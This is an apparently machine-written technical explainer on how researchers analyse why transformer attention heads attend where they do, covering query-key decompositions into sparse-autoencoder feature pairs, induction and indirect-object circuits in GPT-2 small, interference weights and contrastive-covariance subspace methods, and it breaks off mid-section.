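# Explaining why an attention head attends: query-key analysis, dictionaries of head outputs, and computation spread across heads

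## What an attention head computes, and what reading it alone assumes

A transformer is a neural network that processes text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). At each position, a transformer language model predicts the next token. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the design for machine translation, and today's large language models descend from it. Attention heads are the parts of a transformer that carry information from one position to another. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse-engineer the computations inside trained networks, have mostly studied heads one at a time, looking at where each head attends and then naming it.

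### The residual stream

At every token position the model keeps a running vector, which *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the residual stream. It starts as the token's embedding, a learned vector. Each layer computes something from the running vector and adds the result to it. What a layer adds stays there unless a later layer cancels it. After the last layer, a matrix turns the vector into logits, one number for each token in the vocabulary. A higher logit means that token is more likely to come next.

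Attention layers alternate with MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers, which process each position separately. GPT-2 small, the OpenAI model used in much of this research, has 12 attention layers of 12 heads each. Every head and MLP layer adds its output to the vector at each position, so that vector equals the token's embedding plus the outputs of all earlier heads and MLP layers at that position. The input to a head in layer 9 therefore contains much more information than which token is at that position.

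### Where a head attends

Take a query position $q$, the token that is attending, and a key position $k$, a token it may attend to. The head multiplies the residual vector $x_q$ by a matrix $W_Q$ to get a query, and $x_k$ by a matrix $W_K$ to get a key. Both are short vectors, often of 64 or 128 numbers; this length is $d_{head}$. The attention score is their dot product, scaled down:

$$s_{qk} = \frac{(W_Q x_q)^\top (W_K x_k)}{\sqrt{d_{head}}} = \frac{x_q^\top W_{QK}\, x_k}{\sqrt{d_{head}}}, \qquad W_{QK} = W_Q^\top W_K$$

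The right-hand form replaces separate queries and keys with one matrix that takes in two residual vectors and returns a score. The score is linear in each vector separately, so if both vectors are sums of parts, the score is exactly a sum over pairs of parts. Dividing by $\sqrt{d_{head}}$ is meant to keep scores from growing with the width of the head. If the entries of a query and a key are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance $d_{head}$, so without the division wider heads would produce larger scores. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that large scores leave the next step with extremely small gradients.

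That next step is the softmax, which turns the scores for one query position into weights that sum to one:

$$A_{qk} = \frac{e^{s_{qk}}}{\sum_{j \le q} e^{s_{qj}}}$$

The sum stops at $q$ because this kind of language model cannot use later tokens. The weights $A_{qk}$ make up the attention pattern, which is what researchers usually plot.

The softmax makes the attention weight on each key position depend on the scores of all the others. Suppose three positions have scores of 3, 1 and 0. Their weights are then about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. If the middle score rises to 3, the weight on the first position falls to 0.49, though its own score has not changed. Adding the same amount to all three scores would leave the weights unchanged. In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) therefore build their method around the idea that a contribution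 to a score matters only insofar as it raises that score relative to those of the competing tokens.

(Real models are a little messier. Many normalise the residual vector before the head reads it, some add bias terms, and many use rotary position embeddings, which rotate queries and keys by an angle that depends on position. Franco and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, one can fold the biases and rotations into the token vectors and still describe each head by a single QK matrix.)

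### What a head moves

A separate pair of matrices decides what the head does with the positions it attends to. The value matrix $W_V$ reads each attended vector, the head averages the results using the attention weights, and the output matrix $W_O$ writes the average back into the residual stream at the query position. Only the product of the two matrices matters for the result, so the head adds

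$$\sum_{k \le q} A_{qk}\, W_{OV}\, x_k, \qquad W_{OV} = W_O W_V$$

Vaswani and colleagues described an attention layer as concatenating the results of its heads and multiplying the long vector by one large matrix. Elhage and colleagues showed that this equals running every head separately and adding up their outputs. This equivalence makes a single head look like a natural object to study, but it doesn't establish whether training gives each head a self-contained job.

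A head's QK matrix determines where it attends and its OV matrix determines what it outputs, and this split can cause visible errors. In a model with a single attention layer, a head that makes "mind" more likely after "keep … in" and "bay" more likely after "keep … at" must also make "bay" more likely after "keep … in" and "mind" more likely after "keep … at". Its QK matrix gives both "in" and "at" high scores for attending to "keep", but its OV matrix then has the same effect on the output scores in either case, raising those of both "mind" and "bay". Elhage and colleagues frequently found such errors in their one-layer models.

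With the attention pattern held fixed, an attention layer is a linear function of its inputs, so it is easy to trace where information came from. But Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* that Anthropic's earlier tracing work, which froze the patterns, left out why the heads attended where they did, and that on many prompts this is the crux of the computation.

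A large attention weight also doesn't always mean that much information moved. The weights must sum to one, so a head has to attend somewhere even when no key matches its query well. Some heads default to one position, often the first token, where the value vector is small and the head's output is close to zero. Elhage and colleagues therefore plot attention weights multiplied by the length of the value vector.

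### Features and sparse autoencoders

Researchers usually describe what a head reads from a residual vector in terms of features. A feature is a direction in activation space that represents one property of the input, such as "this token is a first name". Single neurons are poor units for this description because many MLP neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things.

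The leading explanation is superposition, in which a network can represent more features than it has neurons or dimensions by giving them directions that overlap slightly. The overlap does little harm as long as few features are active at once. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) explains why polysemantic neurons imply superposition. A neuron writes along only one direction, so later layers need other neurons' outputs to tell its several meanings apart.

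A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, small network that tries to undo the superposition. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, write its decomposition of an activation vector $z$ as

$$z = \sum_i f_i(z)\, d_i + b + \varepsilon(z)$$

The $d_i$ are the feature directions in the dictionary, which usually has many more entries than $z$ has dimensions. Each $f_i(z)$ measures how strongly feature $i$ is active; none is negative and nearly all are zero. The vector $b$ is a constant, and $\varepsilon(z)$ is the reconstruction error, the part of $z$ that the dictionary doesn't capture. Training reduces this error while keeping the number of active features small.

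L0 and loss recovered measure how well the SAE works. L0 is the average number of features active at a token. Loss recovered compares the damage from replacing an activation with its reconstruction to the damage from setting it to zero. If the model's prediction loss is 3.0 normally, 4.0 with the activation set to zero, and 3.2 with the SAE's reconstruction, the SAE has recovered 80% of the loss. Improving one measure tends to worsen the other, since a dictionary that lets hundreds of features fire at once reconstructs more but explains less. A person or language model names each feature afterwards by reading the texts on which it fires, so a label like "first name feature" is a hypothesis.

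### Interventions

Correlations between activations and text can't establish that the activations affect the model's output, so most of the studies also intervene on the model. In ablation, researchers remove an activation and measure what the model can no longer do. In patching, they replace an activation with the one the model computed on a different prompt. In steering, they scale a feature up or down and measure how the output changes.

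The results of ablating a head depend on what replaces its output. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) found that setting the output to zero gave noisy results, perhaps because later layers rely on its average value. They instead replaced the output with its average over similar sentences, which removes only the information that varies between those sentences.

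### Induction heads, the best case

Some heads do seem worth studying individually, and induction heads are the standard example. Suppose "Harry Potter" appears in a text and "Harry" appears again later. A model that never saw the name in training can still predict "Potter", and this requires two heads in different layers.

The earlier head is a previous-token head. At "Potter", it attends one token back and writes to the residual stream that the previous token was "Harry". When "Harry" appears again, the induction head in the later layer forms a query from it. This query matches the key at "Potter", which contains the previous-token information. The induction head therefore attends to "Potter", and its OV matrix copies that token, raising its logit. Elhage and colleagues call this K-composition, meaning that one head's output helps form another head's keys. It needs two layers, and they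 found no induction heads in one-layer models.

The rule works for any pair of tokens, so it can be tested on random ones, where ordinary knowledge of language doesn't help. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defines an induction head by its behaviour on a repeated sequence of random tokens. The head must attend to the token that followed the current token's previous occurrence (prefix matching) and raise that token's logit (copying). In practice, researchers often look at the attention pattern first. The Alignment Forum post *causal scrubbing results on induction heads* picks out two candidates from the second-layer attention patterns of a two-layer model run on "Mrs. Dursley, Mr. Dursley, Dudley Dursley".

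Ablations also support the account. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports tests on made-up token sequences whose structure a model has to learn from the prompt. Zeroing all the induction heads reduced models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to chance, while a model with 3 billion did much worse but stayed above chance. Zeroing the same number of randomly chosen other heads had little effect. The weights look simple too. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues proved in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) that training a simplified two-layer transformer keeps its parameters within a 19-dimensional subspace, and they found that three of those dimensions account for the induction head's emergence.

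Olsson and colleagues' broader thesis is that induction heads account for most of a model's ability to learn from its context. The evidence for this is weaker. They rate the evidence as strong and causal for small attention-only models, and as medium and correlational for large ones.

The two-head account of induction is slightly simplified even for the model that made it well known. Elhage and colleagues later found a bug in the code behind their diagram of which heads feed which. The corrected diagram shows that two of the induction heads also take input from a head that attends to the last several tokens.

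### The indirect object circuit in GPT-2 small

Wang and colleagues applied the same style of analysis to indirect object identification (IOI), a task in ordinary English. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", a model should continue with "Mary", the indirect object. One way to do this is to list the names, drop the one that occurs twice and output the one that remains. Over 100,000 examples, GPT-2 small gave the correct name a higher logit than the other name 99.3% of the time, with an average difference of 3.56.

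Wang and colleagues found the heads responsible by working backwards from the output with path patching, which changes a head's influence only on chosen later components. Their circuit has 26 heads in seven named classes.

| Class | Active at | Attends to | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous Token Heads | "went" | first "John" | copy the name one position forward |
| Duplicate Token Heads | second "John" | first "John" | mark the repetition and its position |
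| Induction Heads | second "John" | "went" | do the same by the induction route |
| S-Inhibition Heads | final "to" | second "John" | steer the Name Movers away from "John" |
| Name Mover Heads | final "to" | "Mary" | raise the logit of the attended name |
| Negative Name Mover Heads | final "to" | "Mary" | lower the logit of the attended name |
| Backup Name Mover Heads | final "to" | names, in varying ways | take over when the Name Movers are gone |

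Several of these labels are well supported. The three Name Movers put an average attention weight of 0.59 on the indirect object. When Wang and colleagues passed name tokens directly through the heads' OV matrices, the same name was among the top five logits over 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

The 26 heads kept 87% of the model's logit difference when the study ablated everything outside the circuit except the MLP layers. A harder test removes the same heads from the circuit and from the full model, then compares their logit differences. The gaps were small when the test removed random sets of heads or whole classes of them. But a search for the worst sets found gaps of up to 3.09, nearly the size of the original logit difference, so the circuit is not a complete account of how GPT-2 small does the task.

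Later evidence is mixed. *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (2025) describes a toy model with one layer and two heads that solves a symbolic version of the task perfectly. The heads have clearly separate roles. One attends to both names in the opening clause, while the other attends to the subject of the main clause and the name that does not recur. But Franco and colleagues traced GPT-2 small one prompt at a time and found that its circuit depends heavily on the order of the names, so the seven classes describe an average over sentence templates.

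### Three claims inside the head-by-head reading

Vaswani and colleagues wrote in 2017 that individual heads "clearly learn to perform different tasks". Studying heads one at a time on that basis relies on three claims, any of which could be false even if the other two are true.

Reading a head alone assumes that it has one job. The name "Name Mover" comes from a head's behavior on indirect object identification (IOI) sentences. Using it as the head's name assumes that the head does the same thing on recipes, Python code and French. The IOI study gives some reason to doubt this. Its Induction Heads copy tokens on random repeated sequences, as the definition requires, but in the IOI circuit their output marks a position. It is unclear whether these are two jobs or one job with two uses, and Wang and colleagues did not work out the mechanism.

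Reading one head alone assumes that a job sits in one head. When Wang and colleagues ablated all three Name Movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because the backup heads took over. Anyone judging by that ablation alone would have concluded that the Name Movers hardly mattered. Such redundancy is a fairly mild problem, since you can still read several of the heads separately. It would be worse if a job were spread so thinly across heads that you couldn't see it in any single head. This hypothesis is called attention superposition.

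Even if a head has several jobs, it may not share any of them with other heads. Luger and colleagues point out that a head, unlike a neuron, writes into many dimensions. It can put unrelated results in different directions, and later layers can tell them apart using that head's output alone.

An attention pattern shows where a head attended, but not what in the two tokens produced the high score. Anyone who explains the head from its pattern alone has to assume why it attended there. If a Name Mover attends from "to" to "Mary", the same pattern could arise because "Mary" is a name, because something in the query lowers the score for the token "John", or because something lowers the score for the position where "John" first appeared.

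Wang and colleagues had to build special prompts to separate the token signal from the position signal. Both mattered, but the position signal mattered more. The previous-token head is an even clearer case, because its pattern shows only that it attends one token back. Its role in induction can be seen only by looking at the keys of a head in a later layer.

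## Breaking an attention score into feature pairs

An attention pattern doesn't show why a head attends to a particular token, such as why a Name Mover attends to "Mary". The algebra of the attention score offers a way to find out. If we can write the residual vectors at the query and key positions as sums of features, we can write the score as a sum over pairs of features, one from each position. Kamath and colleagues call the contributions of these pairs QK attributions.

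### Multiplying out the score

Suppose a researcher has trained a sparse autoencoder on the residual vectors that a head reads. It writes the vectors at the query and key positions as

$$x_q = \sum_i f_i(x_q)\, d_i + b + \varepsilon_q, \qquad x_k = \sum_j f_j(x_k)\, d_j + b + \varepsilon_k$$

Both positions share the dictionary directions and the constant $b$. They differ in which features are active and in the errors. Now write $w(u,v) = u^\top W_{QK}\, v / \sqrt{d_{head}}$ for the score the head would give to a query-side vector $u$ and a key-side vector $v$. Substituting the two sums into the score gives

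$$s_{qk} = \sum_{i,j} f_i(x_q) f_j(x_k)\, w(d_i, d_j) + \sum_i f_i(x_q)\, w(d_i, b) + \sum_j f_j(x_k)\, w(b, d_j) + w(b,b) + E_{qk}$$

$$E_{qk} = w(\varepsilon_q, x_k) + w(x_q - \varepsilon_q, \varepsilon_k)$$

The first sum pairs every active query feature with every active key feature. The next two sums pair the features on one side with the constant on the other, and $E_{qk}$ is the sum of all products that involve an error. The terms add up exactly to the score, for the same reason that $(a+b)(c+d)$ equals $ac+ad+bc+bd$.

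The head can't treat all these pairs separately, though. In GPT-2 small, $W_{QK}$ is a 768 × 768 matrix, but it is the product of two matrices that meet in only 64 dimensions, so its rank is at most 64. Menary, Kaski and Freitas (2024), in *Transformer Normalisation Layers and the Independence of Semantic Subspaces*, point out that this rank limits the span of what the head can attend to. At least 704 of the 768 dimensions on each side have no effect on the score. A table of $w(d_i, d_j)$ for 16,000 features would have 256 million entries, and its rank would still be at most 64, so training can't set the entries one by one. (Some methods, including that of *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026), skip the dictionary and look for the head's few directions themselves.)

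Most models normalise the residual vector before a head reads it, which disturbs the linearity. Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, and applies learned scales and offsets. Elhage and colleagues showed that everything except the division can be folded into the neighbouring weights. The division scales the whole vector by a single number. If we fix that number at its value on a given prompt, the terms still add up to the score. This is the simplest version of the linearised normalisation that Kamath and colleagues apply to their feature vectors.

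However, the divisor depends on the whole vector, so removing one feature rescales the terms of all the others. Menary and colleagues prove that subspaces avoid this interference only if they are orthogonal to one another and each contributes a part of constant length. It's less clear how much this matters in practice. When they perturbed the vector lengths by up to 10% in models they had trained to do addition, attention switched to a different token about 1% of the time.

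Rotary position embeddings make the query-key matrix depend on the distance between the two positions. The query's rotation and the key's rotation combine into one, $R_{k-q}$, so the head uses $W_Q^\top R_{k-q} W_K$ in place of $W_{QK}$. For any one pair of positions this matrix is fixed, so the score can still be expanded into feature pairs. But the weight on each pair of features now changes with distance, and part of the score reflects positional information that no residual-stream feature contains.

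### Terms that cancel in the softmax

The terms can be misleading even when they are exact. For example, an invented head can attend to only two tokens, "Sally" and "park", and the feature "seeks a name" is active at the query position. The numbers in the table already include the scale factor, and any term not listed is zero.

| Query side | Key side | Score for "Sally" | Score for "park" |
|---|---|---|---|
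| "seeks a name" | "name" | 3.0 | 0 |
| bias | "name" | 1.2 | 0 |
| "seeks a name" | "place" | 0 | −0.4 |
| "seeks a name" | bias | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| **Total** | | **8.2** | **3.6** |

The softmax gives "Sally" a weight of $1/(1+e^{-4.6})$, or about 0.99. The largest term in its score is the 4 from "seeks a name" and the key-side bias. Kamath and colleagues list terms by magnitude, so this one would come first, but it has no influence on where the head attends because "park" has the same 4. Deleting it from both scores leaves 4.2 and −0.4, which still differ by 4.6, so the weight stays at 0.99. Deleting the 3 instead lowers the weight to 0.83, and deleting only the 1.2 lowers it to 0.97.

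The same happens to any term that is constant across keys. This covers two parts of the expansion, $w(b,b)$ and the sum that pairs query features with the key-side constant, as well as the bias that many attention layers add to their keys. Namazifar, Hazarika and Hakkani-Tür (2023), in *Role of Bias Terms in Dot-Product Attention*, proved that removing the key bias doesn't change what the attention layer computes. *Multi-Head Self Attention is a Parameter Identification Mechanism* (2026) treats the result as well known.

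A bias on the query side doesn't cancel, because its product with the key varies from key to key. It makes the head favor certain keys whatever the query token is. The 1.2 in the table is an example, and Kamath and colleagues found heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku that favor names in this way.

Features can cancel too. If "Sally" and "park" activated a "noun" feature equally strongly, it would add the same amount to both scores, however large that amount was. A term affects attention only if it varies between keys.

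Normalisation and rotary embeddings complicate this. If the normalisation divisor is 10% larger at "park" than at "Sally", the 4 at "park" shrinks to about 3.6, and a difference of roughly 0.4 remains. Rotary embeddings rotate the key-side constant by a different angle at each position, so its term raises the score at some distances between query and key and lowers it at others. The proof about key biases applies to ordinary dot-product attention, where the bias is not rotated.

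### Comparing two keys

The remedy is to explain differences between scores. For any two keys $k$ and $k'$, the softmax denominators cancel and

$$\ln \frac{A_{qk}}{A_{qk'}} = s_{qk} - s_{qk'} = w(x_q,\; x_k - x_{k'})$$

The score difference therefore determines the ratio of attention between the two keys, regardless of how many other keys there are. The right-hand side has the same form as a single score, so the same expansion applies, with $x_k - x_{k'}$ as the key-side vector. The key-side constant cancels in the subtraction. For "Sally" against "park", the difference of 4.6 consists of 3 and 1.2 from the "name" feature and 0.4 from the head's slight tendency not to attend to places. The score of "Sally" alone does not include the 0.4.

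Another option is to measure how fast the attention weight changes as a term changes, but this fails when the weight is close to 1. Elhage and colleagues warn that a saturated softmax leaves only a small gradient on the key. At a weight of 0.99, the gradient predicts that deleting the term that adds 3 to the score would lower the weight by 0.03, but the actual drop is 0.16.

McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) used score differences to study a real head in *Copy Suppression*. The head, L10H7 in GPT-2 small (layer 10, head 7, counting from zero), is one of the Negative Name Movers in the indirect object circuit. They argue that it has one main role across ordinary text. When earlier layers predict a token that has already appeared, L10H7 attends back to that token and lowers its logit. For example, after "All's fair in love and", it lowers the logit for "love".

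On the indirect object sentences, L10H7 attends from the final "to" to "Mary" more than to the first "John". Its score for "Mary" alone would mix the reasons for this with everything that makes the head attend to names in general. McDougall and colleagues therefore decomposed

$$\Delta s = x_q^\top W_{QK}\,(x_{\text{Mary}} - x_{\text{John}})$$

They split the residual vectors by the part of the model that wrote each piece, rather than into dictionary features. The largest contributions came from pairing the outputs of two Name Movers on the query side with the output of the first MLP layer on the key side. Query and key biases had little effect on the difference. This fits the proposed mechanism, in which the Name Movers have already promoted "Mary" as the prediction at "to", and the first MLP layer's output identifies the token at each key position.

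McDougall and colleagues then split the terms again to test whether L10H7 simply looks for the token that the model is about to predict. If it does, the important part of the query should lie along the unembedding direction of "Mary", which raises that token's logit. For both Name Movers, the rest of the query was slightly more important, and they don't know what it represents. Their decomposition located the source of the preference for "Mary" but ruled out the simplest account of what the head reads from that source.

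### From one prompt to all inputs

The terms so far were computed for one prompt, but in $f_i(x_q) f_j(x_k)\, w(d_i,d_j)$ only the two activations depend on the text. The weight $w(d_i,d_j)$ is fixed once training ends, so one could compute it for every pair of features without running the model and use the resulting table to determine where the head would attend on any input.

Elhage and colleagues did this with tokens in place of features. For a one-layer model with a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, the table has some 2.5 billion entries. They also noted that entries for different queries aren't comparable, and that there is no clearly right way to normalise them. One reason is that each row holds one query's scores for all keys, and adding a constant to the whole row doesn't change the softmax output, so an entry is meaningful only relative to the others in its row.

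McDougall and colleagues computed the equivalent table for L10H7, using each token's unembedding vector as the query and the first MLP layer's output for each token as the key. For 95.72% of the vocabulary, the largest entry in a token's row was for that same token. Row constants don't affect this result because it compares entries within a row. As a control, they put token embeddings on the query side as well, and the match became much weaker. The head therefore seems to respond to a predicted token more than to a repeated one.

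The agreement is weaker on real text. When McDougall and colleagues recomputed the head's attention using only the unembedding direction of each candidate token, they recovered 25% of its effect on the model's predictions. Adding the directions of related words, and fitting a scale and an offset for every token in the vocabulary, raised this to 61%. A less strict test used the head's actual attention, but only to the 5% of context tokens that the model predicted most strongly, and kept only the head's suppression of those tokens. This preserved 76.9% of the effect. The table therefore captures a general tendency of L10H7 but misses much of what its queries contain in practice.

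In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) compute how each dictionary feature would shift the queries and keys of every head in the next layer. In Gemma-2 and Llama-3.1 models, this participation in attention peaks in the middle layers. Because the method uses no prompts, there is no residual vector from which to calculate the normalisation divisor. Liu and Deng instead normalise each feature's vector on its own, and acknowledge that readers may question this choice.

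Individual pairs are harder to interpret. Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs from Google DeepMind, includes a dictionary of about 16,000 features for the residual stream that enters layer 13 of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model. In the table for head 7 of that layer, many of the largest entries pair a feature with itself. "Conditional phrases or questions" has a weight of 0.328 with itself, and "legal terms and references to court proceedings" has 0.324. These entries look sensible because it would be useful for a head to attend to text of the same kind as the current text. The weight of 0.204 between legal terms and political figures also looks sensible. The pair with a query about mould removal and a key about dates has a weight of 0.174, which is harder to explain.

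Many of the large entries come in groups of four, such as this one:

| Query feature | Key: restaurant reviews | Key: quotation marks and apostrophes |
|---|---|---|
| Restaurant reviews | 0.246 | −0.244 |
| Quotation marks and apostrophes | −0.243 | 0.240 |

The restaurant-review and quotation-mark features each increase attention to themselves and decrease attention to each other, by almost equal amounts in all four cases. A single shared direction would produce this pattern. If the two features' queries point in opposite directions along one axis, and their keys point in opposite directions along another, all four scores follow. The head may use this shared direction to distinguish the two kinds of text, or the two features may share it because there weren't enough directions for every feature to have its own.

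In head 0 of the same layer, a single feature, which fires on numerical patterns in lists, is the query in 14 of the 31 largest entries. The keys it pairs with include features for the Hall of Fame, percentages and full stops. It may dominate only because the normalisation layer's learned scales inflate it. GPT-4o wrote the feature labels automatically from example texts, so poor labels probably explain some of the strange pairs in both heads. The tables also leave out the rotary embeddings, so strictly speaking they describe attention at distance zero.

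### Interference weights

Some large entries probably do nothing useful. If 16,000 query directions and 16,000 key directions were all random unit vectors in 64 dimensions, a typical dot product between a query and a key would be about 0.125 in size. But about 3,000 of the 256 million pairs would exceed 0.5 by chance, and a researcher would see those pairs at the top of a sorted table.

Training can choose directions that reduce the most harmful overlaps, but it can't remove them all. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) call what remains interference weights. They reason that if features overlap in the activations, the weights that connect those features must overlap too. They define interference in two ways. One compares each observed weight with the weight an ideal, uncompressed model would have. The other counts a weight as interference if deleting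 it doesn't make the loss worse.

Their simplest model has to reproduce 100 input features after compressing them into 20 dimensions. Ideally each feature would connect only to itself, which would make the table of feature-to-feature weights a 100 × 100 identity matrix. But compression limits the table to rank 20, so unwanted connections between different features, called interference weights, also appear. When Olah and colleagues trained a second copy from a different random start, the real weights, which connect each feature to itself, were positive in both copies, while the interference weights in one copy were unrelated to those in the other.

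In that model, ignoring small weights would partly filter out the interference. A second model, built to resemble trained language models more closely, put 128 features into 16 dimensions and computed a more complicated function. Its real and interference weights overlapped in size, so no cutoff would separate them. Olah and colleagues ask readers to treat these results as preliminary and low in confidence. Neither toy model contains attention, but the rank limit that causes the interference also applies to $W_{QK}$.

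In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) found interference in a trained transformer with one layer, four heads and about 2.9 million parameters. The model has no normalisation or bias terms, which keeps the algebra exact. They rewrote it as 331 million direct weights between tokens, positions, features and output logits. About 105 million of these are QK weights, one for each head and each pair of inputs, where an input is a token or a position.

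Their clearest example is a weight from a token straight to a logit. The model can complete "ACETYLCHOLINE" by predicting "E" after "IN", but the largest direct weight from "IN" is to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. Whenever this weight affects the prediction, it makes the prediction worse, but competing contributions usually outweigh it.

Turner and colleagues scored each weight on effectiveness, which is how much it changes the model's output distribution, and helpfulness, which is how much the loss rises when they delete it. Helpful and harmful weights occurred at every size. The most effective weights were overwhelmingly helpful, but those in the middle range were mixed. QK weights followed the same pattern, though they were generally less effective and less helpful than weights that act directly on the logits. Unlike a direct weight, a QK weight can leave the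 output unchanged because it moves attention between two positions whose contents have the same effect on later components.

Sorting the weights by effectiveness allows a lot of pruning. Removing the least effective 70% raised the loss by only about 0.01 nats (the natural-log unit of loss) from 3.38, and removing 85% raised it by less than 0.1. But the remaining 15% is nearly 50 million of the one-layer model's 331 million weights. In a random sample, 47.6% of the weights were helpful on average, and tens of percent were clearly helpful after allowing for statistical error. Interference explains why some large weights make no sense, but removing it would still leave a large table of weights. Turner and colleagues suspect that progress depends on finding a better set of units than the tokens and features they used.

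Scoring every weight this way is also impractical for large models, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the dictionary size. Olah and colleagues already work with dictionaries of tens of millions of features. Measures that need less compute check whether both features in a pair ever fire together. If they never do, the weight between them has no effect on real text. Reading pairs on one prompt applies this filter automatically, because any pair with an inactive feature contributes zero. Anthropic's original reason for tracing single prompts was to avoid interference. However, the result may not hold for other prompts.

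### What an exact sum leaves open

The expansion holds for any way of writing the residual vectors as sums. McDougall and colleagues used the outputs of earlier heads and MLP layers as the terms. Even random directions would satisfy the equation, because the error term absorbs whatever they miss. Two dictionaries trained on the same model can therefore give different but equally exact lists of pairs for one score. In a larger dictionary, the "name" feature that contributed 3 to the score of "Sally" might split into "first name" and "relative", contributing 2 and 1. Choosing between these descriptions requires other evidence, such as whether removing a feature from the key changes the head's attention as the feature's terms predict.

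The equation also doesn't limit the size of $E_{qk}$. If no feature fired and $b$ were zero, the entire score would be error and the sum would still be exact. Moderate errors also compound, since the score is a product. If a dictionary reproduces both vectors at nine tenths of their true length, the error-free terms make up only 81% of the score. An SAE learns to reproduce the whole residual vector, but a head in GPT-2 small reads at most 64 of its 768 dimensions, so a reconstruction that is good on average could be poor in those 64.

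The number of terms grows quickly. With 50 active features at each position, one score has 2,500 feature pairs, and with 100 it has 10,000. Many terms can be negative, so the ten largest may add up to more than the whole score, with hundreds of small terms offsetting the excess. Whether a few pairs dominate has to be checked for each head and prompt. Researchers can also force the list to be short. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* describes a 2024 method by Wynrow and Sharkey that learns a sparse mask to pick out the pairs that match. But once a mask has removed most of the pairs, the rest may no longer add up to the score.

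## Finding the subspaces in which queries and keys match

Since the expansion into feature pairs is exact for any dictionary, we can't use it to determine which features a head uses. Some researchers have therefore studied the match between queries and keys directly, looking for a few directions in each that account for a head's preference for one token over another. These directions can come from contrasting examples, from the head's weights, or from a dictionary trained to reproduce attention patterns.

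### Contrasting matching and non-matching keys

In *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, Lee, Belinkov and colleagues start with a feature they suspect a head uses, such as the category of an item in a list. They work with the head's low-dimensional vectors, the query $\mathbf{q} = W_Q x_q$ and the key $\mathbf{k} = W_K x_k$. The method has five steps.

1. Collect many queries. Pair each one with a key that matches it on the chosen feature and a key that doesn't, keeping everything else about the two keys the same as far as possible.
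2. For every pair, compute the outer product $\mathbf{q}\mathbf{k}^\top$, a table of each query entry times each key entry. Average these tables over the matching pairs to get $C^+$, and over the non-matching pairs to get $C^-$.
3. Subtract one average from the other: $\Delta C = C^+ - C^-$.
4. Apply a singular value decomposition (SVD), which writes any matrix as a sum of simple pieces, $\Delta C = \sum_m \sigma_m \mathbf{u}_m \mathbf{v}_m^\top$. The $\mathbf{u}_m$ are unit vectors at right angles to one another, and so are the $\mathbf{v}_m$. The singular values $\sigma_m$ give the size of each piece, largest first.
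5. Keep the fewest pieces that account for 99% of the sum of the squared singular values. The number of pieces is the feature's estimated rank. Their $\mathbf{u}_m$ span the feature's subspace in the queries, and their $\mathbf{v}_m$ span its subspace in the keys.

The subtraction works for the same reason that comparing two keys does. The diagonal entries of $\Delta C$ add up to the average score difference between matching and non-matching pairs, apart from the factor $\sqrt{d_{head}}$. Any property that is equally common in both sets of keys contributes equally to both averages and cancels. The full matrix also records the directions that the score difference came from.

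A large singular value doesn't prove that the head uses the feature. Each piece contributes $\sigma_m (\mathbf{u}_m \cdot \mathbf{v}_m)$ to the average score difference, so if its query and key directions are at right angles, the query and key vary together but the score stays the same. Lee and colleagues therefore also had to check that the two directions line up, and that changing a key within its subspace shifts the head's attention.

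### A task with known subspaces

Lee and colleagues first tested the method on a synthetic task whose hidden variables they had chosen. A single attention head receives 16 vectors of 32 numbers each. Each vector contains two hidden variables and one of ten labels, mixed together by fixed random matrices. The head also receives a selector vector, which has no label but contains the same values of the two hidden variables as one of the 16, mixed by different matrices. The head has to attend to the matching vector and output its label.

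Each hidden variable is a list of 1s and −1s in one version of the task and a list of numbers drawn from a Gaussian distribution in the other. Lee and colleagues trained heads with 8 or 16 dimensions and varied the length of the two variables. The heads reached 99% accuracy, except for the 8-dimensional heads on the Gaussian version, which reached about 85%.

The method recovered the right rank for both variables as long as the head had enough dimensions for both. It also recovered their geometry. A variable made of three numbers, each 1 or −1, has eight possible values, which form the corners of a cube. When Lee and colleagues projected queries and keys onto the recovered subspaces, both landed on the corners of a cube, with matching queries and keys at the same corners.

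For the causal test, they took the key that the head attended to and another key chosen at random, and swapped only the parts of the two keys that lay in the recovered subspaces. Over 51,200 test cases, swapping the parts for both variables moved all of the attention to the other position. Swapping random subspaces of the same size moved much less. (This control is less informative when the two variables nearly fill the head, because a swap of almost the whole key moves the attention whatever subspace one picks.)

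The synthetic task also exposed two problems. When the head had too few dimensions for both variables, it represented them in shared dimensions, and the recovered ranks became unreliable. Even when there was enough room, the entries within a variable were independent of one another, and the head matched them separately. The method still returned each variable as one subspace because Lee and colleagues had defined the contrast over whole variables. A recovered subspace can therefore be correct even if the model doesn't match it as a single unit.

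### Categories and bindings in language models

Lee and colleagues then applied the method to two open models, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen 3 4B Instruct. They began with filter heads. When a prompt lists items of several kinds, followed by an instruction to pick out the fruits, a filter head attends from the end of the prompt to the fruits. The researchers built 2,000 such prompts and chose the three heads with the clearest filtering. For each category, they contrasted the keys of items in the category with those of all other items.

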